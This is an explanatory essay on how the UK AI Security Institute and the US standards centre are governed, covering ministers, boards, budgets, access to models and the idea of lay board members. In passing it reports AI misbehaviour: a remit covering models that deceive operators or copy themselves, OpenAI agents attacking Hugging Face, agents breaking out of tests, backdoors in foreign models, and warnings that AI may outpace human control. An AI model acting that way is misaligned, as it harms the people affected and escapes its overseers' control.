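# How AI safety institutes are governed, and whether lay members could sit on a board

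## What AI safety institutes, boards and lay members are

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, the month of the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

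AI safety institutes test models that the public has not yet seen, and ministers and companies may act on the findings, so it is fair to ask who oversees the institutes and whether an ordinary member of the public could help do so. Some specialist fields already include lay people in oversight. The board that oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales must have a majority of members who have never been lawyers. AI safety institutes have no obvious place for a lay member. The UK, US and Japanese institutes are units inside a government department or agency, and giving one of them a board with public members would take several separate choices, which people tend to treat as one when they talk about "a statutory footing".

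### What an institute does and cannot do

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the UK, US and Japanese bodies in their first year and found that each was basically a technical team inside government, with a remit for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their main activity is evaluation, which means giving an AI system tasks to learn how it behaves and what it can do, especially where it might help with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They also do research, work on technical standards, and cooperate with companies and other governments. The balance of this work differed a lot between countries. In autumn 2024 only the UK institute, which had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US institute had $10 million and about a dozen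 staff. Japan's planned no research and development of its own and intended to use tests from partner institutes.

The limits of an institute's powers are clearest in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ministers asked the institute to evaluate advanced systems, do foundational safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The evaluations were to cover misuse, harm to society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control, for instance a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. But the government also wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. If a test finds something alarming, the institute can tell the company and the minister, but it must leave any action to others. Its access to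 models also depended on companies' promises. The leading companies had pledged priority access to the institute's predecessor, a government taskforce, and ministers said they would seek the same for the institute.

That division of labour looked much the same in July 2026. The OECD's entry in its database of AI policies, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), listed tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, before and after release, among the institute's main activities. The OECD categorises the institute under advisory bodies.

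The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models and takes part in the international network of institutes, but Araujo and colleagues treat it as a different kind of body because it regulates the whole EU market for AI. The office can carry out inspections, order corrections, restrict a release and impose fines, according to an August 2026 summary on veda.ng, a personal site. These powers make it a regulator, which is a body with legal power to order, license, restrict or penalise. The testing institutes have no such powers.

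Araujo and colleagues mostly see this as a strength. A small expert team can move quickly when it doesn't need the procedures that fairness requires of anyone who gives out money or penalties. They also note the criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, however productive, might affect their impartiality. That is probably the best reason to want an outsider on a board, though it doesn't settle whether the outsider should be a layperson or an expert with no ties to the companies.

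### Governing boards and advisory committees

A governing board decides a body's strategy, oversees its head and answers for its conduct. An advisory committee gives advice that the body or the minister may decline. The two are easy to confuse because both often have "board" in their titles. The UK institute began with a chair, Ian Hogarth, and an External Advisory Board inherited from the taskforce, but the structure set out in its founding paper does not include a governing board.

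The UK government's *The role of the arm's length body board* (2022) is guidance for public bodies that work at some distance from ministers, known as arm's length bodies. Under it, a "fiduciary" board sets the body's culture, strategy and operating plan, and its members owe legal duties. An "advisory" board comments on the same matters, but its advice is not binding and its members do not owe those duties. Even so, the accounting officer, the official who answers for the body's money, should follow the advisory board's advice except in very exceptional circumstances, and needs a clear and open reason to depart from it.

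A board is only partly responsible for an agency's money. HM Treasury's *Specimen framework document Executive agencies* is a template for agencies that belong to a department. Under it, the minister approves the agency's strategy and annual plan, and the department's most senior official advises on the size of its budget. The board works within those limits, and its outside members check that the budget is sound and that the plan fits it.

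The power to choose or remove the head of the body is a better sign of whether a board governs. At the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient-safety failures in England, the non-executive members appoint the chief investigator with the Secretary of State's consent, according to the body's framework agreement with DHSC, the health department. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and the non-executives, so the government still has indirect influence. Inside a department, a minister or an official directly appoints the head of an office or taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook*, a guide to the types of UK public body. Outsiders who can neither choose nor remove the head will find it hard to do more than comment.

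The board, the minister and the chief executive share responsibility for an arm's length body. According to *Arm's length bodies*, an Oxford University Press chapter for law students, the non-executive board is responsible for delivery and the minister is accountable to Parliament for overall performance. The Treasury template adds a personal duty for the chief executive, who must give evidence when MPs on the Public Accounts Committee summon them.

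The Scottish Government's *On Board*, a guide for members of statutory boards, leaves operations to the chief executive alone and gives members no authority to instruct staff. At a testing institute on that model, a board might decide whether to prioritise biological misuse or loss of control, but no member could order the team to rerun a test.

### Who counts as a lay member

A lay member is someone chosen for a seat because they have no professional or financial stake in the field concerned. Lawmakers usually define the term by what disqualifies a person, and they disagree about how broad the exclusions should be.

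Schedule 1 to the Legal Services Act 2007, on *The Legal Services Board*, counts a person as lay only if they have never been a barrister, solicitor, notary, licensed conveyancer or one of several other kinds of legal professional. The General Medical Council (2015), which regulates UK doctors, defines a lay person more strictly in its rules for panels and tribunals, as someone who has never been on the medical register and does not hold the qualifications to apply for it. A medical graduate who never registered as a doctor would probably not count as lay.

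UK research ethics committees, which judge whether studies on people are ethical, have defined "lay" in several ways. *Additional Provisions Relating to Ethics Committees* (2015), part of the clinical trials regulations, barred people from lay seats while they worked in medical, dental or nursing care or conducted clinical research. A retired nurse could therefore qualify. Half the lay members had to meet a stricter test, but its wording (people "who are not, or who never have been" health professionals) makes it unclear whether past service disqualified someone. *Amendment of Schedule 2 to the Clinical Trials Regulations* required a full meeting to include one lay member who had never been a health professional or an employee of a health service body, which would exclude a hospital receptionist. The Health Research Authority's *Information for potential Research Ethics Committee Members*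 had a looser test, which excluded lay applicants only if they were currently registered as healthcare professionals.

New regulations replaced all this on 28 April 2026. The Health Research Authority's *REC member roles and designations* now defines lay members as people who have no professional experience or qualifications in health or social care and play no part in setting up or delivering research in those fields. This excludes retired doctors but allows lawyers, academic ethicists, chaplains and veterinary surgeons.

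American ethics boards instead use a positive test, which requires at least one member whose "primary concerns" are in nonscientific areas. Two federal agencies with almost identical rules gave differing definitions and examples of a nonscientist, according to *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department.

A lay member is harder to define in AI than in medicine or law. Those professions keep registers, so a rule can define a lay member as someone who has never been on the register. Nobody needs a licence to build a language model, so a drafter would have to rely on employment or financial interests, such as whether a person has ever worked for an AI developer or holds shares in one. The drafter would also have to decide what counts as part of the AI field.

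Lay members also sit alongside other kinds of outsiders. A stakeholder member represents an affected interest, such as a company, a union or a campaign group. The Cabinet Office separates stakeholder groups, made up mostly of representatives of organisations, from expert committees of outside specialists who advise independently. An independent expert knows the field well but represents no interest in it. A non-executive member is any board member who is not on the body's staff, whatever their background. The UK government's *12 Principles of Governance for all Public Body NEDs* (2021) lists "special knowledge" among the qualities that non-executives bring, so a former research director at an AI company could be a good non-executive but could never be a lay member.

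A family doctor on a panel that advises an AI institute is an expert in her own job but a layperson on the panel, like the vet on the ethics committee. This is true only if the panel's work doesn't involve her profession. If the panel assesses diagnostic software, she works in the field concerned. If it chose her for her knowledge of infectious disease, she is there as an expert, and if a doctors' association sent her to argue its case, she is a stakeholder.

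A trade-union nominee may never have built an AI model or owned shares in a company that does. Under a definition like the one in the 2007 schedule on *The Legal Services Board*, adapted to AI, she could hold a lay seat. But her union chose her to speak for members whose jobs AI may change, which makes her a stakeholder member. A law meant to appoint disinterested people therefore has to address the reason for an appointment as well as who is excluded.

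The retired software engineer is hard to classify. If the rule covers only current work, he becomes lay when he retires. If it excludes anyone who has ever worked in the field, and the field is software, he can never be lay. If the field is the development of advanced AI and he spent his career on payroll systems, he could be lay under either rule, unless he still holds shares in a firm that now sells AI. He would fit an ordinary non-executive seat better, because his experience would count in his favour there.

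### What "a statutory footing" can mean

Putting an institute on a statutory footing means giving it a basis in an Act or an equivalent law. The phrase doesn't specify which aspects of the institute the law covers. An Act can name the institute, so that a minister can no longer abolish it by announcement. It can also set the institute's tasks, give it powers such as a right to demand access to a model, make it a separate legal person, or require it to have a board.

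Legal personality is a body's capacity to hold rights, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Many well-known public bodies lack it. The Met Office, for example, is an executive agency, which "legally remains" part of its department, according to the UK government's *Public bodies*. The combinations below follow from the Cabinet Office handbook and the Treasury template.

| Kind of UK body | Basis in legislation | Separate legal person | Board |
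|---|---|---|---|
| Office or taskforce in a department | No | No | Sometimes |
| Executive agency | Sometimes | No | A full board only where size or separateness calls for it |
| Independent Monitoring Board (prisons) | Yes | No | Yes, of unpaid volunteers |
| Statutory office-holder | Usually | Sometimes | No, the office is one person |
| Non-departmental public body | Varies | Usually | Usually |

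A basis in law, legal personality, a board and powers are separate features, and a public body can have some without the others. The prison boards have had a basis in law since the Prison Act 1952 but have no legal personality of their own. A statutory office-holder can have legal personality but no board, because the institution is one person. The government can also create a body with legal personality without a dedicated Act, by setting it up as an ordinary company. The EU's AI Office has the power to fine, although it is part of the European Commission.

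### From a law to a lay seat

For a member of the public to vote on the strategy of an institute that sits inside a government department, Parliament would first have to pass a law making the institute a separate body with a governing board. It would also have to reserve seats on that board for lay members and define "lay" precisely enough to exclude people the seats aren't meant for.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean answering yes to the next. An Act could name the institute and list its tests but leave it where it is, under the same officials. A separate institute could be run by a single office-holder instead of a board. A governing board could consist entirely of executives, scientists and former civil servants. The steps also don't have to come in order. Ministers already appoint non-executive members, without any Act, to give strategic direction to some offices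 inside departments. They could appoint a layperson to an AI institute on the same terms now, and could end the arrangement just as easily.

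## The UK institute: a unit inside a government department

The AI Security Institute has a chair and a vice-chair but, as far as the government has made public, no governing board. It is a directorate, meaning that civil servants run it as a section of a government department, and it takes orders from the department's senior officials and ministers.

The institute has been close to ministers from the start. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between then-Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that they told him the pace of development surprised even them. The government then set up a small team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which described itself as "a start-up inside government", and turned it into the institute in November 2023.

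In its founding paper, the UK government argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. That is a good reason to keep the testers inside the state, but a weaker reason to keep them inside a department, since some separate public bodies also handle secrets. For example, AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, is a government-owned company with its own board.

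### Which department hosts the institute

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham had abolished almost immediately after becoming Prime Minister in July 2026. According to a UK government notice on DSIT's web page, its responsibilities went to the Cabinet Office, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

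The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from 22 July 2026, lists the institute among the responsibilities that "will move to the Cabinet Office", along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. The fact sheet gives no completion date, so the paperwork may have taken months. Later events are consistent with the move. In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered press questions about the institute, and the Cabinet Office announced its new vice-chair. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, also places responsibility for AI in the Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which houses Number 10. The wording on the institute's website is probably out of date.

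Under the July fact sheet, the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, and BIST has science and innovation. BIST still comes up in connection with the institute, including in a Commons committee report of November 2026, probably because the two departments share an AI minister. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* explains that Kanishka Narayan holds the post jointly in both. His speeches can appear under both departments' names.

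### From the testers to Parliament

If a researcher at the institute thinks her team should drop its work on persuasion and study biological weapons instead, she can tell her managers, who can raise it with the directors. In November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed in that role a briefing on AI risk, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Early in 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to *AI Security Institute*, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

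The directors report to the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, usually through a director general. The permanent secretary answers to ministers for the department's work and to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee for its spending.

The institute has several ministers above it. Narayan speaks for it in public and attends Cabinet. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Louise Haigh as the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office. Burnham outranks both, and on 30 November 2026 he announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. The July fact sheet put an AI Taskforce in charge of the government's overall AI strategy. Apart from its name, this taskforce has little in common with the one from 2023. The fact sheet doesn't explain which of these people or groups instructs the institute's directors from day to day.

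Ministers have used their authority over the institute to make large decisions. In February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in a speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, and said its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. On the same day DSIT's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. In it, Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". That is a bit hard to accept, because the original remit had included harm to society, which could have covered a study of biased systems.

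Ten days later, Kyle (2025) set out the change to Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*. He also placed a letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, in the libraries of both Houses, promising to keep them up to date on the institute's work. He had already made the decision, and he needed no vote because no Act set the institute's name or tasks.

Burnham has directed it in much the same way. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and that he was opening its expertise to other countries. These are choices about what a small team works on and whom it serves. At a body with a governing board, the board would normally make them, within limits the minister sets.

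Parliament can question the people in this chain, but it can have trouble reaching the institute itself. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. Almost two months later its chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the request had not been confirmed until that week, and that the institute had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that this was not how he expected public institutions to work with Parliament. He asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

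The delay overlapped with the move between departments, which may explain part of it. Still, the copy to Narayan matters because under the Osmotherly Rules, a long-standing government convention, civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers. A committee that can't get answers from the institute's director therefore has to press the minister. At a separate public body, a committee could also summon the chair of the board, who would answer for the board's own decisions.

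### What the institute cannot do in its own name

The institute has no legal personality of its own, so in law it is the department, which is part of the Crown. This affects its dealings with anyone outside government.

Apart from any contractors or people on loan from elsewhere, the institute's testers are civil servants, employed by the Crown and managed by the department. They must follow the Civil Service Code, which forbids disclosing official information without authority. The institute would need the department's agreement to offer a machine-learning engineer a salary above the usual civil-service range. A separate body might have more freedom over pay, though often only as much as ministers and the Treasury allow.

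Agreements with AI companies work similarly. The institute advertises a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, DSIT announced an agreement with Anthropic on AI and economic growth. A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties intend to do and is not enforceable in court, so the institute can put its name on one. A company that wanted a binding contract, for instance to protect details of an unreleased model, would have to sign it with the department or its minister. Likewise, anyone suing over the institute's conduct would have to sue the government.

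The department also controls the institute's budget. The Treasury gives money to the department, ministers and officials decide the institute's share, and the permanent secretary answers for how the institute spends it. The directors can argue for more, but a minister can redirect any of the institute's income.

Members of the public can request information from the institute under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers government departments. The department must respond, but it can refuse on several grounds, such as national security or commercial interests. Most of these grounds would also be open to a separate institute, but one works differently inside a department. The Act allows a public body to withhold information when a "qualified person" reasonably believes that releasing it would harm the conduct of public affairs, and in a department headed by a minister, that person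 is a minister. A politician could therefore decide to keep the institute's internal discussions private, subject to a public interest test and an appeal to the Information Commissioner.

Most of Whitehall works this way. Burnham could move the institute easily because its staff and contracts stayed with the Crown and there was no separate organisation to consult. He could also have changed the department responsible for a separate body, but that body would have kept its own board and contracts.

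### A chair without a board

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, has chaired the institute since it began, and Raconteur still named him as chair in July 2026. The government appointed him to lead the taskforce in June 2023 and said he would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. When he started, he did not need the votes of any colleagues.

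The chair of an ordinary board runs its meetings, leads the other members in holding the chief executive to account, and often has a say in hiring or removing that person. Hogarth has no board to lead, and the institute's directors report up through the civil service. His influence depends on whether ministers and staff listen to him.

The reorganisation of July 2026 tested that influence. Burnham abolished the department that housed the institute, and Hogarth publicly warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, called the decision "a big mistake". Hogarth may well have been right, and he was free to criticise the government openly, which a serving civil servant could not have done. But other people had made the decision about his institute. A chair with a statutory board would probably have lost the argument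 too, since Prime Ministers can reorganise departments as they like, but the board could have kept its own powers through the move.

The vice-chair's role is even less defined. Jade Leung came to the original taskforce from OpenAI. She had been the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, both full-time. On 23 September, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would step back from both jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She would then become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, while holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

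The announcement says she would "continue to provide strategic advice" in these roles. It mentions no meetings to chair, staff to oversee or board to sit on, so the vice-chair appears to be an adviser with a senior title. It doesn't say who made the appointment, but the Cabinet Office issued the announcement jointly with Burnham and Narayan, so the decision was almost certainly the government's. Leung helped to build the institute's technical work, which makes her well qualified to advise but means she can't bring an outsider's view of it.

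If ministers appointed a layperson to a similar post, that person would have the same standing as Leung, with a title and perhaps a regular meeting with the directors, but no power to stop anything.

Burnham's Cabinet committee on AI is the nearest thing to a group with authority over the institute. Its ministers can settle government policy and expect the institute to follow it. The committee isn't the institute's board, because it covers AI across government and has no particular duty to look after the institute or check its work.

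### The advisory board of 2023

The Frontier AI Taskforce did have an outside group. In September 2023 it named an External Advisory Board with seven members:

| Member | Background in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher on AI alignment, formerly at OpenAI |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ |
| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser |
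| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Matt Clifford | Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit and chair of ARIA, a government research funder |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |

The group could advise, but it couldn't hire or dismiss Hogarth or set the taskforce's budget. It was also less external than its title suggests, since three of the seven members held security posts in the government and a fourth was organising the government's summit. These members could be useful to a team that needed secret intelligence about cyber attacks, but they were badly placed to challenge the government if it misused the team's findings.

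Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, came closest to being a lay member. But the taskforce presented the group as an expert board, and one of its subjects was the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, so she most likely sat as an expert. Nobody seems to have described her seat as a place for the public.

When Sunak launched the institute in November 2023, the government said the board would advise it from then on. The public record of the board seems to end there. The government doesn't seem to have announced that the board had closed, and the Cabinet Office didn't mention it when it named a vice-chair in September 2026. The board may have stopped meeting without any formal decision. An advisory group with no basis in law can end this way because nobody has a duty to keep it going or explain its absence.

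Several members went on to other work connected with AI policy. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report*, which Kyle cited to Parliament when he explained the institute's new name. Clifford took a global lobbying role in 2026, and the chair of a UK parliamentary committee wrote to the government with concerns about it. Whether or not those concerns were justified, it is difficult to rely on experts for independence, because the people who know enough to advise an AI institute are often people whom AI companies or other governments would like to hire.

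### Who decides what the public sees

On 29 November 2026 the directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about the risks of advanced AI. The next day he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. His office announced that he had asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. The letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) appeared on the government's website about ten minutes after the announcement and on the institute's own site the same day. Burnham also sent the MPs his own letter, which his office released that evening as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

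In their assessment for him, the directors wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. As a result, they said, the prospect of systems that improve themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

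Some of this rested on the institute's own measurements. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute put the doubling time at under five months, and it said the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

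So the public read this warning because the Prime Minister wanted it to. He was about to ask other countries for an agreement on AI at the G20, and the letter supported his case. It's good that he released the whole letter, including the directors' uncertainty, instead of only the sentences that helped him. But we can learn little from this episode about what would happen to a letter that embarrassed him. If the directors had written that a government plan to put a particular model into the benefits system was unsafe, Burnham could have disagreed and kept the letter private, and the directors would have had no clear right to publish it themselves. Someone would have had to leak it or win a freedom of information request.

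Even so, ministers don't seem to control everything the institute publishes. It regularly posts research on its website, including a study of AI persuasion that appeared in *Science*. It has also estimated that freely downloadable models lag the best closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, a narrower gap than in 2025. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute published a letter in September 2026 containing an awkward fact: by Anthropic's own account, only organisations in the US could use its Mythos 5.1 model. The institute apparently has real freedom to be candid, but that freedom depends on habit and the goodwill of whichever ministers are in office.

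A board wouldn't automatically change this. Its members could publish a warning against a minister's wishes only if the law, or the agreement between the body and its department, gave them that right.

### Money, staff and access to models

The institute is large compared with its counterparts. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, October 2026) put its technical staff at "over a hundred". *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV on 30 November, reported that the American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. That implies a UK budget of about $80 million a year, or about £60 million at the summer 2026 exchange rate.

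On 24 October, a few days before the Budget, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would be about two years of funding at the current rate, though the article doesn't give the period the money covers. The Prime Minister's Office later spoke of £500 million from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but those sums also pay for cyber defences and for the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so they shouldn't count as the institute's budget.

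The institute's funding doesn't give it the right to test models, and companies can legally refuse access. It gets access before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, The Indian Express reported in October 2026.

The weakness of this arrangement showed in September 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham's reply, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, dealt with AI and national security in general terms. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before. There were also reports that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the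 US had reviewed them.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, so it wasn't clear whether they included Mythos 5.1. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. Narayan said he was very confident that testing would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

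After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the parliamentary committee chair who had raised Clifford's new job asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that the UK shouldn't need the companies' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would take a new law, and even a law might not have been enough in September if Anthropic was following a request from its own government. Britain could have threatened to keep the company's products out of the UK, but it would then have had to decide whether it was willing to go without them.

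On 30 November Burnham was still calling on the companies to be transparent, and he offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation of their models.

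## The US centre: a unit of a standards agency

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency inside the US Commerce Department. NIST keeps the country's measurement standards, such as the official second and kilogram, and publishes technical guidance that most companies follow by choice. NIST was therefore a natural place for a body that tests AI models but has no power over the companies that make them.

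The centre has no Act of its own and no governing board. Since November 2023 it has had three names and at least four heads, and Congress didn't vote on any of those changes.

### A founding that needed no Act

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. The order gave the Commerce Department and NIST a list of jobs, such as writing guidelines and benchmarks for advanced models, but didn't mention an institute. The department announced one two days later, during the Bletchley summit, to do the work. *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, an article on the government technology news site MeriTalk, credits the order with creating the institute, which is fair as shorthand.

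The president can use an executive order to direct a federal agency to use the powers it has, but not to give it new ones. NIST already had the powers it needed. Congress had long ago given it a general remit for measurement and standards, and in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 it added work on measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy. An agency can normally group its staff into a new office to do work that the law already allows.

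Congress has one small role. The Commerce Department's annual funding Acts usually require it to give the appropriations committees 15 days' notice before it shifts money to reorganise or rename an office, or to relocate its staff. The committees can object, but the department only has to notify them.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he issued a new order directing his senior advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025). The institute survived because its legal basis was NIST's own remit, not Biden's order. But that remit permitted NIST to run an institute without requiring it to, so Trump's officials could have closed it about as easily as Biden's had opened it.

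### The change to CAISI in June 2025

In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited two unnamed sources for a plan to keep the word "safety" in the institute's new name. But on 3 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its advisers and staff in a slide presentation that Lutnick had acted "under the direction of President Trump" and that the centre would stay within NIST.

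Lutnick, a Cabinet secretary, made the change in a statement, much as Peter Kyle had renamed the British institute in a speech four months earlier. The change didn't need an Act, a published regulation or a period for public comment.

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same". This is mostly right, since the centre kept its voluntary agreements with AI companies, its evaluations and its work on technical guidelines. But the new task list, as MeriTalk reproduced it, narrowed the evaluations to "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also added assessments of foreign AI systems, including a search for hidden backdoors, and a duty to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

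That last duty could make the centre's testing less useful to other countries, which may be slower to believe results from a team that also has the job of arguing against their laws. Cooperation has continued, however. NIST's AI news lists a joint exercise by the British and American institutes and a paper on evaluation from the international network of institutes, which has also dropped "safety" from its name.

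Lutnick said in his statement that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It's not obvious which standards he meant, because the institute's guidance had always been voluntary.

### The change to CAISSI in 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, across the executive branch. The order covers official letters, websites, reports and "other non-statutory documents", according to the text printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. It changed the vocabulary, and the centre tests the same kinds of model as before. Under the order, SI means exactly the technologies that the existing legal definition of AI covers, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies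 to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people.

NIST edited its main AI web page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed. The centre had its current name by 12 October, when news reports were using it. It is less clear who approved the name, and on which day. Simply swapping the terms would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so somebody also chose to rearrange the words.

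The task list on the centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, matches the one from June 2025 almost word for word. It replaces "AI" with "SI" and drops a couple of references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

If Congress had written the name "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" into law, the exception for statutory documents would have required Trump's officials to keep it in legal documents until Congress amended the law. Some members of Congress want to put the centre into law, but none of their bills had passed when Trump signed the order. An Act that fixed only the centre's name and tasks would still have left Trump and Lutnick free to choose who runs it.

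### Directors and the people above them

On paper, the centre's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary, who reports to the president. The president nominates the NIST director and the Secretary, and the Senate confirms them. The centre's director needs no confirmation and has no fixed term.

In April 2026, officials asked the centre's director, Collin Burns, to resign days after he took the job. The White House had realised that he was a former Anthropic researcher, according to a *Washington Post* account relayed in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes him as fired.

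The government could have barred him only from testing Anthropic's models if it was worried about a former employee testing the company's products, which can be a reasonable concern. Earlier officials had accepted similar backgrounds: Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the same institute in 2024, had previously worked at OpenAI. Anthropic was also on poor terms with the administration in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected the company, after a dispute involving its models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

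CAISI can't penalise anyone, but the department it belongs to can. An AI company that submits an unreleased model for voluntary testing is giving it to part of the department that decides what the company may export.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced Burns and left after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure to MeriTalk in July, but the department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader as of 8 November, according to the Associated Press.

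While this arrangement lasts, Raman both runs the centre and is supposed to supervise it. He may be doing both jobs well, but he also has a whole agency to manage, and there is one fewer official who might notice a problem. A governing board would normally appoint the interim head and oversee the work until it found a permanent one.

### The halt in publication

The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun to ask why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly stopped appearing. Unlike some other claims about the centre, the halt in publication is something anyone can check on its website.

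The centre still publishes some guidance. On 16 October it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency and the federal cyber security agency. The paper sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do things that nobody told them to do, such as breaking out of a test. The guidance is substantial, and timely after the attack on Hugging Face, but it is advice for developers and gives the public no information about how any particular model performed.

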